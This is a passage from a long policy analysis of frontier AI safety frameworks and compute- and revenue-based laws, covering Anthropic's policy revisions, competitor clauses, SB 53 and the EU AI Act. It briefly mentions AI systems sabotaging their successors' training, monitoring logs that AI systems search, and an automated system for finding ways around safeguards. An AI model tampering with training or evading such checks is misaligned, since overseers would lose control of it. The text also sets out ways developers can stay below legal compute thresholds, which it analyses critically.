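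These are good arguments against fixing every term in advance, but they don't justify giving the developer the final say on what a flexible term means. A company could publish its reading of an unclear rule before it tests the model. It could also promise to apply the stricter reading until it has revised the text, much as courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Under that promise, OpenAI would have had to apply the misalignment safeguards in February. However, companies might respond by promising less.

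Gallagher prefers an outside body and points to US accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Such a body could keep the wording flexible without letting the company choose how to interpret it. But it would have to work quickly, since Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep Think update.

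## When do developers change the threshold instead of the model?

Anthropic rewrote its own rules on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy changed both the thresholds and what the company must do when it reaches them. In the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think, by contrast, the companies kept the wording of their rules and argued about what it meant.

### What version 3.0 changed

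| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Implied promise to pause | No general promise to pause |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, starting with the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at double the earlier pace of AI progress |
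| Sabotage by AI systems | No category of its own | A separate category |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Plans for future safeguards | Later levels largely undefined | A public Roadmap of non-binding goals |

The old policy implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not keep risks acceptable. The new one splits the safeguards into two lists. The first contains what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections. The second contains Anthropic's recommendations for every leading developer, including security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model, but the company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

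Under the AI research thresholds in its old policy, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" for any model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. The case had to explain the risks from a model with bad goals and how the company had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the automation threshold but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced that threshold with one that a model would reach only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

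Anthropic kept doing the work that went with the old threshold. It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without conceding that it was required to. The new sabotage category also covers AI systems with only moderate autonomy, if people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive assets. Such a system might, for example, tamper with the training of its successors. Anthropic promised to describe this risk in its new Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers it in more than sixty pages.

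A Risk Report must state how much risk remains after safeguards and why Anthropic believes the benefits justify it. The company also promised to admit when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models pose similar ones. If its decision to proceed depends heavily on that comparison with rivals, the report needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission.

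### The revisions that followed

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February and published a marked-up comparison each time. Two of the revisions changed the AI research threshold. Version 3.1, in April, specified that the pace of AI progress had to double, because readers had wondered whether doubling researchers' productivity would be enough. Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly alter the substance on the policy page, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog.

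Version 3.4, in July, dealt with the case where AI speeds up research but other things slow it down. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Double that pace would be a gain of about 81 times in a year. If good ideas became harder to find, so that the yearly gain would be only threefold without AI, and AI brought it back to ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace of progress compared with what it would have been, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of a self-reinforcing process.

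Each of these changes removed an easier way to reach the threshold. They also fit the danger Anthropic describes, which is runaway acceleration. A company that wanted only to avoid its own rule would not have kept the words "observe or expect", which allow a forecast of doubled progress to meet the threshold.

The change to the threshold for novel weapons, in version 3.3, is harder to classify because Anthropic raised the threshold in one respect and lowered it in another. In February, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and the weapons had to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, a model has had to be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists, but the weapons need only threaten damage comparable to that of COVID-19.

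The change mattered within weeks, when Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below the new threshold in June. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That comes close to the February wording, although the model might still have fallen short on the scale of damage. But Anthropic had little reason to avoid the threshold, because crossing it would mainly have required the company to extend its existing filters to more uses and to advise policymakers.

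Other revisions changed who can check the company. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 guaranteed the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, whereas earlier versions had promised them to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic attributed this change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. The policy relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, so the change left fewer people able to do that. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

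### Crossing a threshold in a share prospectus

In an amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the AI research threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also warned in that filing that it might rewrite the policy. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing again to say that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. That is how it could also say, on 9 November, that Mythos 5.2 had probably not met the threshold.

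Under the old policy, crossing this threshold would have required security against state-backed attackers, which Karnofsky saw no way to build in time without a pause. The new policy requires work Anthropic had already planned, such as security research and a central log of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for signs of trouble. A month earlier, Anthropic had finished one of the main items, an automated system for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards. Zinner found no announcement of the crossing in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

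Anthropic declared a threshold crossing less than nine months after removing the prospect of a pause, which supports Karnofsky's view that this prospect had discouraged honest classification. But there are at least two other explanations. One is that progress was speeding up. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that the pace had reached 1.97 times the baseline by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold. Another is that a company selling shares has its own reasons to disclose, because investors can sue over omissions and faster progress may attract them.

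### The argument for changing the commitment

Anthropic justified the February rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from a shared limit but anyone who accepts it alone loses.

Anthropic's argument begins with the claim that other developers will not slow down. It pointed to a political climate that favours competitiveness and to slow progress on safety in the US government. Yet it also credited its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, so rivals may also follow Anthropic when it withdraws its promises. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's partial pause over Astra in August suggests that rivals will sometimes slow down, at least when their own models alarm them.

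The second premise is that falling behind would make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Any company can say this about itself, and the belief is convenient for one that earns money by staying ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes part of this objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practices but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he now wants the industry to slow down, and Anthropic delayed training its next model that month. A delay of weeks sets a company back much less than the pause of perhaps years that Karnofsky had feared, so it doesn't refute the premise, but it does show that the setback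 depends on how long the slowdown lasts.

The third premise is that one company cannot build the higher safeguards by itself. Anthropic's main evidence is a report in which RAND, a research organisation, said that SL5, the highest of its security levels, was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. But Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call for roughly SL4, one level lower. RAND's finding about SL5 doesn't show that one company can't reach SL4, although doing so may still be too expensive or too slow.

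From these premises, Anthropic concluded that it should change the commitment before it reached the higher thresholds. It rejected the alternative of defining the safeguards for those levels so loosely that it would easily comply, because that would go against the spirit of the policy. The obvious objection is that a promise to pause protects outsiders only if it holds in the case Anthropic described, where the safeguards are missing and stopping would put the developer at a serious disadvantage.

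### A broken promise?

Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, give a mixed verdict in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Their first reaction was rather negative. They thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought an actual pause would have shown governments and rivals that the company took the danger seriously, in a way that a report admitting high risk would not.

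Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the policy more closely, mainly because they thought the Roadmap and Risk Reports made Anthropic more transparent and helped compensate for the changes. They were also less concerned than others about losing the commitment to pause, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and partly because a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if rivals lacked similar ones. The written promise was therefore always conditional. But Williams and Freund accept that many people had taken it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. This criticism is fair, because Anthropic gained trust from that generous reading and so shares responsibility for it.

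They saw three options for Anthropic. It could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and later used the escape clause, or dropped the promise openly and added new measures. They thought the second option would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk, and they preferred the third. They also wanted Anthropic to make more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and to push harder for regulation, since its own argument implies that only rules for everyone can solve the problem.

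Whether the new measures make up for the old promise depends on Anthropic carrying them out. It has completed some Roadmap goals on time or early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished the automated system for finding weaknesses in October, ahead of a January 2027 deadline, after comparing it with several months of results from outside hackers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes one of the goals Anthropic has added, a proposal for policies on the speed of AI research. But Anthropic chooses these goals and grades its own progress, and none of the goals would stop a release.

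### How competitor clauses work

Anthropic's escape clause depended on what competitors did, and it broadened over time. The 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it applied if a rival had reached one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also urge the US government to act.

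OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause with more conditions. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Defenders of such clauses argue that an unconditional promise is hard to believe. Suppose that safeguards would cost $80 million each for a rival and for the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections. Because a disaster would hurt the whole industry, each company's safeguards are worth $50 million to itself and $50 million to the other.

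| | Rival keeps its safeguards | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **Heron's developer keeps its safeguards** | Both gain $20 million | Heron's developer loses $30 million, rival gains $50 million |
| **Heron's developer drops them** | Heron's developer gains $50 million, rival loses $30 million | Neither gains or loses |

If Heron's developer promises to keep its safeguards whatever happens, and the rival believes it, the rival does better by dropping its own. The rival may not believe the promise, since being the only one to keep safeguards would cost the developer $30 million. A promise to match the rival is more credible and gives the rival a reason to keep its safeguards. If the rival drops them, so will Heron's developer, and the rival will get nothing instead of $20 million.

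This works only if each company can see what the other is doing. Suppose both start with safeguards that deserve a score of 10, but each underrates the other's by 2 points because much of a company's security is secret. Heron's developer rates its rival's safeguards at 8 and lowers its own to 8. The rival rates those at 6 and lowers its own to 6. After one more round, the scores are 4 and 2, although neither company wanted to weaken its safeguards and neither broke its rules.

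OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival would slow the decline. If each company must stay 1 point above the score it sees for its rival, the scores after two rounds are 7 and 6. The decline stops only if the required lead is at least as large as the error, here 2 points. Sharing evidence about safeguards would reduce the error.

In version 3.0, Anthropic reversed its clause, which now starts from lower commitments and promises stronger safeguards in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that meets the AI research threshold, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors, provided it has strong evidence that all those with such models can make that case. It will try to adopt any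 better safeguard that a competitor has shown to be practical, but it doesn't promise to delay development to do so.

With perfect information, the two approaches could lead to the same safeguards, but they differ when Anthropic is unsure. Under the old clause, it needed a reason to lower its safeguards, so they stayed high when it was in doubt about rivals. The new clause requires it to delay only if it has strong evidence, so it can continue when in doubt. In a close race between secretive companies, Anthropic will usually be in doubt. The promise to delay when ahead also becomes weaker the longer Anthropic delays, because it applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead, and waiting reduces that lead.

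Anthropic can still pause voluntarily. Since April, the policy has stated that the company would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances.

### A separate framework for the law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, separate from its voluntary policy. The law does not set the level of safety that such a framework must achieve.

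| | Voluntary policy | Compliance framework, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Also cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Regular reports | Public Risk Reports every three to six months | Summaries of risk from internal use, sent to the state about every three months |
| How the company can change it | Board approval, after consulting the Trust | Publication of the change and a justification within 30 days |
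| What happens after a breach | Internal investigation and damage to its reputation | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |

Because of this separation, some dangers Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy still appear in a document the state can enforce. The separation also makes the Risk Reports look like a smaller concession. Williams and Freund note that the content of the Risk Reports broadly matches what California and the EU already expect companies to report. The main addition is that Anthropic publishes them, whereas the reports to California on internal use are confidential.

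Critics of laws like SB 53 warn that companies will promise less once a regulator can fine them for breaking a promise. xAI's removal of its numerical limits, six months after the law made them enforceable, fits that prediction. Anthropic's history mostly doesn't, because the company had been loosening its commitments well before SB 53 became law in September 2025. In October 2024, it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before its models reached the level below. That May, about a week before it first applied ASL-3, it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky had been pushing for the full rewrite since early 2025.

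The fine under SB 53 is small compared with the cost of major safeguards. A company can also avoid a violation by amending its framework first, because the law requires it to explain a change but does not forbid it to lower its standards. A company that expects to miss a commitment therefore has some reason to revise it in advance.

The law may more clearly affect where companies put their promises. Anthropic can list ambitious goals in its voluntary policy and keep the enforceable document closer to the legal minimum. That could encourage it to set more ambitious goals, since missing a Roadmap goal carries no fine. But nobody outside the company could then enforce its most ambitious promises.

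### Making revisions slower

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the officer is in charge of. The board approves the changes after consulting the Trust, but does not need its consent. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so it can change a threshold just before it classifies a model.

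A waiting period would make it harder for developers to change a threshold instead of the model. If looser thresholds took effect only after six months, Anthropic would have had to judge Mythos 5 in June by February's wording on novel weapons as well as May's. Tighter thresholds could still take effect at once. The developer would have to say in advance which changes counted as looser, and this would sometimes be disputed, because a revision can loosen a threshold in some ways and tighten it in others, as the May revision did. In disputed cases, the developer could apply both versions until the waiting period ended.

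The drawback of a waiting period is that mistakes would last longer. Anthropic found its AI research threshold unclear twice within five months, and a waiting period would have left it with wording it no longer thought described the danger. It could still have published its new interpretation immediately and reported the result under each version, so outsiders could see whether the revision changed the result.

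## How do compute and revenue triggers in law affect models and companies?

A developer can rewrite its own framework, but only lawmakers or regulators can change a legal trigger. The main triggers in force or about to take effect depend on training compute and company revenue. Neither measures danger directly, but a developer can work out both before testing a model.

### Four laws and two numbers

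| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and risk summaries, report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
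| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A model that crosses the EU's compute threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

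A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, so a notice can be due before the model exists. The developer may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but not that its safeguards have removed the risk. Its duties continue while the Commission decides.

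These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market by that date into compliance. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. It did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models, the National Law Review reports, and the Commission's power to fine began as scheduled that August.

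The EU's compute threshold may change. The news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can raise it without a new law. In spring 2026 the Commission's website described the threshold as under review, but the July 2026 legal text still set it at 10^25.

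California sets two levels of duty. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments. The statute's civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so smaller ones face no such fine for neglecting their duties.

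New York and Illinois copied most of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a regulatory template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. The New York dates and penalties in the table come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois added the audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two laws. A late draft of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and charges large developers for the cost of administering the law.

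### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it trains on. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

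Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half the American one. A model with 70 billion parameters would cross the EU threshold after about 24 trillion tokens.

In the other method, a developer multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on chips with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

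Deciding which operations to include is harder. The guidelines' general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counts towards the EU total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Testing the finished model |
| Writing private synthetic data, including discarded drafts | Writing synthetic data that anyone can access |
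| Training an older model whose weights the new one reuses | Training a "teacher" model whose outputs the new one learns from |
| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |

A developer may use any estimation method that it believes is accurate to within 30%. If it estimates 8 × 10^24 operations and the real total is 30% higher, the model used 1.04 × 10^25. Any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 could therefore belong to a model that has crossed the 10^25 threshold, even if the developer followed the guidelines honestly.

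In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) proposed counting only the compute used in pretraining, the first and largest stage. They argued that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and that developers repeat it too often to keep measuring it. That was reasonable at the time, but leaving out the later stages could now miss much of the total. In July 2025, xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". California's law explicitly counts the later stages.

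### Growing a large model from a small one

A developer that wants a stronger model without crossing a compute threshold can start from a smaller model it already has. In model expansion, the developer copies the smaller model's parameters into part of a larger one, adds new parameters and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects experiments in which this reduced the computing needed to reach the same performance by between 20% and 76%. If a model would take 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch, a 20% reduction brings it to 1.2 × 10^25, still above the EU threshold of 10^25, while a 50% reduction brings it to 7.5 × 10^24, below the threshold. With a 76% reduction, a developer could stay below the threshold with a model that would otherwise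 have needed up to about 4.2 × 10^25 operations.

The upper figure is probably too high. It comes from an image model, and the largest saving Pistillo and Villalobos list for a language model is about 60%. The models were also very small. BERT-Base, for example, has about 110 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has more than 3,000 times as many. The estimates assume that the savings carry over to much larger models, but Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments were not designed to measure this.

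The Commission's guidelines close part of the gap by adding the compute used to train the small model to the total. But in one of the experiments, that compute was only about 1% of the total, so the developer would keep nearly all of the saving.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower threshold for expanded models: 5 × 10^24 operations in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest savings. On average, this would treat equally capable models more alike. But a developer that saved 20% would face the EU duties with a model equivalent to one trained from scratch with 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which would be exempt. Developers and regulators could also dispute whether a model was "expanded".

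### Learning from another model's outputs

Distillation, in which a developer trains a large teacher model and then trains a smaller student model on its outputs, could save more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a student can need as little as a tenth of its teacher's compute for comparable abilities, though their plotted results show a saving of about 60% for the same performance. They warn that a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student.

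Suppose a teacher model the size of Llama 3.1 generates one trillion tokens of training data for a 70-billion-parameter student model, which trains on ten trillion tokens in all. Training the student takes 4.2 × 10^24 operations. Generating the data takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 0.8 × 10^24. The student's total is 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold, because the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher do not count.

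Counting discarded drafts can push the student model over the threshold. If the teacher model generates ten drafts and the developer keeps the best, generating the data takes 8 × 10^24 operations and the student's total rises to 1.2 × 10^25. The developer could get back under the threshold by publishing all the drafts, since public synthetic data is exempt.

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted regulators either to cover every student model whose teacher exceeded the compute threshold or to lower the threshold tenfold for students. The Commission's later guidelines instead exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total. The Commission can still regulate a strong student by designating it on the basis of its capabilities.

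California has no such power to designate, but its law covers the company as well as the model. A developer that trains the hidden teacher becomes a frontier developer, and if it is large, it must assess the risks of using the teacher internally. The student needs no transparency report unless it passes 10^26 operations itself. Using a hidden teacher would therefore let the developer avoid some of the duties attached to a release, but not the framework requirement or the fines.

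### More thinking, less training

A developer can also shift compute from training to use. A model that spends longer on each question, or tries many answers and picks the best, can match one that had more training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per request can make up for about a hundredfold difference in training compute. In mathematics and programming, compute at use can make up for an even larger difference.

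None of the four laws counts the compute used to run a model towards its trigger. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest converting excess running compute into an equivalent amount of training compute, but they recognise that regulators would struggle to monitor it. They also point out that relying on running compute is expensive, because the developer pays for training once but for running the model with every request. This approach would suit a model with a few demanding customers better than a chatbot with a billion users.

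### Building on someone else's model

The Commission treats a company that modifies another's model as a provider, the company legally responsible for the model, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original training used 3 × 10^25 operations, a second company could use 9 × 10^24 to modify the model without becoming its provider. According to the FAQ, the high threshold is meant to spare most businesses that adapt models from a provider's duties.

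Two companies can together exceed 10^25 training operations without either being responsible for the resulting model. Suppose one trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.6 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, but the second company used slightly less than a third of the original amount, which is the level at which it would become responsible. The first is generally not responsible for what others do with its model. The guidelines call the one-third rule "indicative", so the Commission could decide such a case differently.

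Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a stricter threshold for American rules, under which fine-tuning would count once it used more than 15% of the original compute. They assume that a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors, is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.15. On that assumption, 14.4% more compute reduces the loss by 2%, about the smallest improvement they could distinguish from noise.

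### Do these techniques defeat the threshold?

Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds fairly hard to evade because, with a given design and training method, less compute produces a weaker and therefore less dangerous model. They regard efficiency gains from better methods as gradual, so a regulator can account for them by adjusting the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a developer near a compute threshold can choose the technique that lowers its count the most, without waiting for the whole field to improve. But developers would use most of these techniques anyway to save money, so a regulator can infer little about motive from their use. A regulator would have much better evidence of avoidance if a developer discarded a useful technique because its compute counts toward the threshold, or chose a more expensive one because its compute doesn't.

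Heim and Koessler also want compute to serve only as a first filter, with capability tests deciding which safeguards a model needs. The EU comes closer to this than the American states, because the Commission can still designate a model that is below 10^25. The state laws don't cover models below 10^26, however capable they are. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers' models might one day need further legislation.

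### Are models piling up below the lines?

Stopping slightly short of a compute threshold should only slightly reduce a model's performance. A developer planning 1.1 × 10^25 operations could cut the run by 10% and finish at 9.9 × 10^24. By the scaling rule that Pistillo and Villalobos use, the model's test loss would rise by about 1.6%, less than the 2% they treat as detectable.

The saving matters most to mid-sized developers. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $100 million, which implies roughly $10 million for one of 10^25. If the EU duties cost $5 million, they would add 50% to that cost for a company making a single model of that size. The leading companies have little to gain, because their best models are far above 10^25 and they already do much of the required work under their own frameworks. Any bunching should therefore appear mainly among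 smaller developers.

The available counts can't show whether companies keep models just below legal compute thresholds. By Pistillo and Villalobos' count, around 20 models had passed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and none was known to have passed 10^26. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold within months. These totals don't show how many models are just below or just above a threshold, so they are not evidence for or against such a response.

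Outside estimates may be too rough for such a test. Many developers no longer publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders have to infer them. The research group Epoch AI identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations, the lower line at which the EU usually starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that another 126 were possibly above it, which means Epoch could not confidently place nearly two-fifths of the candidates. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model at 9 × 10^24 could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, and a cluster just below 10^25 would not be detectable.

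The EU's AI Office is better placed to check because providers of general-purpose models must document the compute they used and show it to the Office on request, even for models below 10^25. Open-source models below that threshold are exempt. The Office could compare the number of models reported between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 with the number just above 10^25, and look at how each developer accounted for synthetic data and reused weights.

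Even a clear cluster of models just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations could have causes other than avoiding the law. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek could have tripled that and remained below the threshold. Its founder had said that year that the company's main problem was the US ban on exporting advanced chips. A chip shortage could limit training at any level, whereas a developer avoiding the law would likely stop close to 10^25.

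Changes in training methods can also lower a model's compute count. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because it was getting better returns from work after pretraining. OpenAI would have had that commercial reason regardless of the law. A legal motive would be more plausible if a developer changed its methods only for models that would otherwise have been just above a threshold.

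### Triggers that follow the company

A developer can't lower its revenue by redesigning a model. It is also hard to get under the revenue threshold by splitting the company, because the three state laws add up the revenue of all businesses under common control. An AI laboratory owned by a very large advertising or retail company therefore counts as a large developer as soon as it starts training its first frontier model, even if the model never earns anything.

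Some companies could still gain from keeping their revenue under $500 million. Suppose the duties of a large developer cost $5 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of revenue. Giving up revenue is worthwhile only if the company would otherwise end the year less than $25 million above the threshold. A company that doubles its sales every year would probably jump past that range. Because the duties depend on the previous year's revenue, holding back some sales in December would delay them by a year at most.

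The more serious weakness is that revenue is a poor indicator of danger. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a model with more than 10^26 operations and sell nothing. In California it would not have to publish a safety framework, and the civil penalties would not apply to it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, suggests that the trigger could instead be a company's spending on AI research and development. That would cover the laboratory without revenue. It would also give companies a reason to record research spending under other headings, but auditors already check company accounts.

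Requiring a developer to meet both a compute and a revenue trigger makes the heavier duties easier to avoid, since the developer only has to stay under one of them. A company with $50 billion in revenue is outside the state laws if none of its models has passed 10^26 operations. In California, a company that has crossed the compute threshold once can't get out of the law by making its next model smaller, because the law covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model.

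California may adjust both its compute and revenue thresholds. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue meets both criteria well for companies that publish their accounts. Developers can also predict their compute before training, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because the records usually belong to the developer or its cloud provider.

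### Leaving a market out

A developer can also leave its model unchanged and not offer it where the rule applies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer outside the EU can avoid becoming the provider by excluding European distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way". A customer that builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe becomes responsible instead.

Meta did something similar in 2024, though not because of the compute threshold. In July it told the news site Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It cited the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". When Llama 3.2 came out in September, its licence withheld the rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, but the text-only models remained available.

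That same July, Meta had released the largest Llama 3.1 in Europe, a model trained with nearly four times the threshold compute. The largest multimodal model, which Meta withheld from Europe, was built on a 70-billion-parameter text model whose training had taken about 6 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold. The systemic-risk duties also would not apply for another year. Axios reported that Meta's concern was data protection law, particularly whether it could train on European users' data.

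The case shows that a company will withhold a model over legal uncertainty, but not how much the rules would have cost Meta. A company that wants a law changed also has a reason to blame that law in public.

Withholding a model from a market makes sense when complying with local law costs more than the market is worth. Suppose complying with EU law would cost the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, $30 million, and Heron would earn $750 million a year worldwide. The developer should comply if Europe brings in 20% of that, or $150 million, but stay out if Europe brings in only 3%, or $22.5 million. Because much of the cost is the same however many customers a developer has, developers with few European customers are the most likely to leave.

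Delaying a release often costs a developer less than withdrawing it. If European compliance work takes three months, delaying the launch everywhere would cost Heron's developer about $188 million in sales, while delaying it only in Europe would cost about $38 million. A late European release may therefore mean that the developer is complying with the rules but doesn't want its other customers to wait.

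Companies can less easily avoid the American state laws by blocking local users. California defines a frontier developer by whether it trains a model, not whether it sells to Californians, so a company based in San Francisco would still be covered if it blocked users there. The Illinois draft requires a filing from any large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state. To avoid filing, a company would have to give up its Illinois customers and any work it does there, and the fines are small enough that few would find this worthwhile.

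## Why would a company adopt a limit before the law requires one?

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, almost two years before any of the laws in the last section imposed duties on it. One reason to adopt voluntary limits early is to forestall a law, which means making it less likely, later or milder. Economists developed the theory of forestalling by studying polluters, which face the same choice between acting voluntarily and waiting for a law.

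### What it is worth to head off a law

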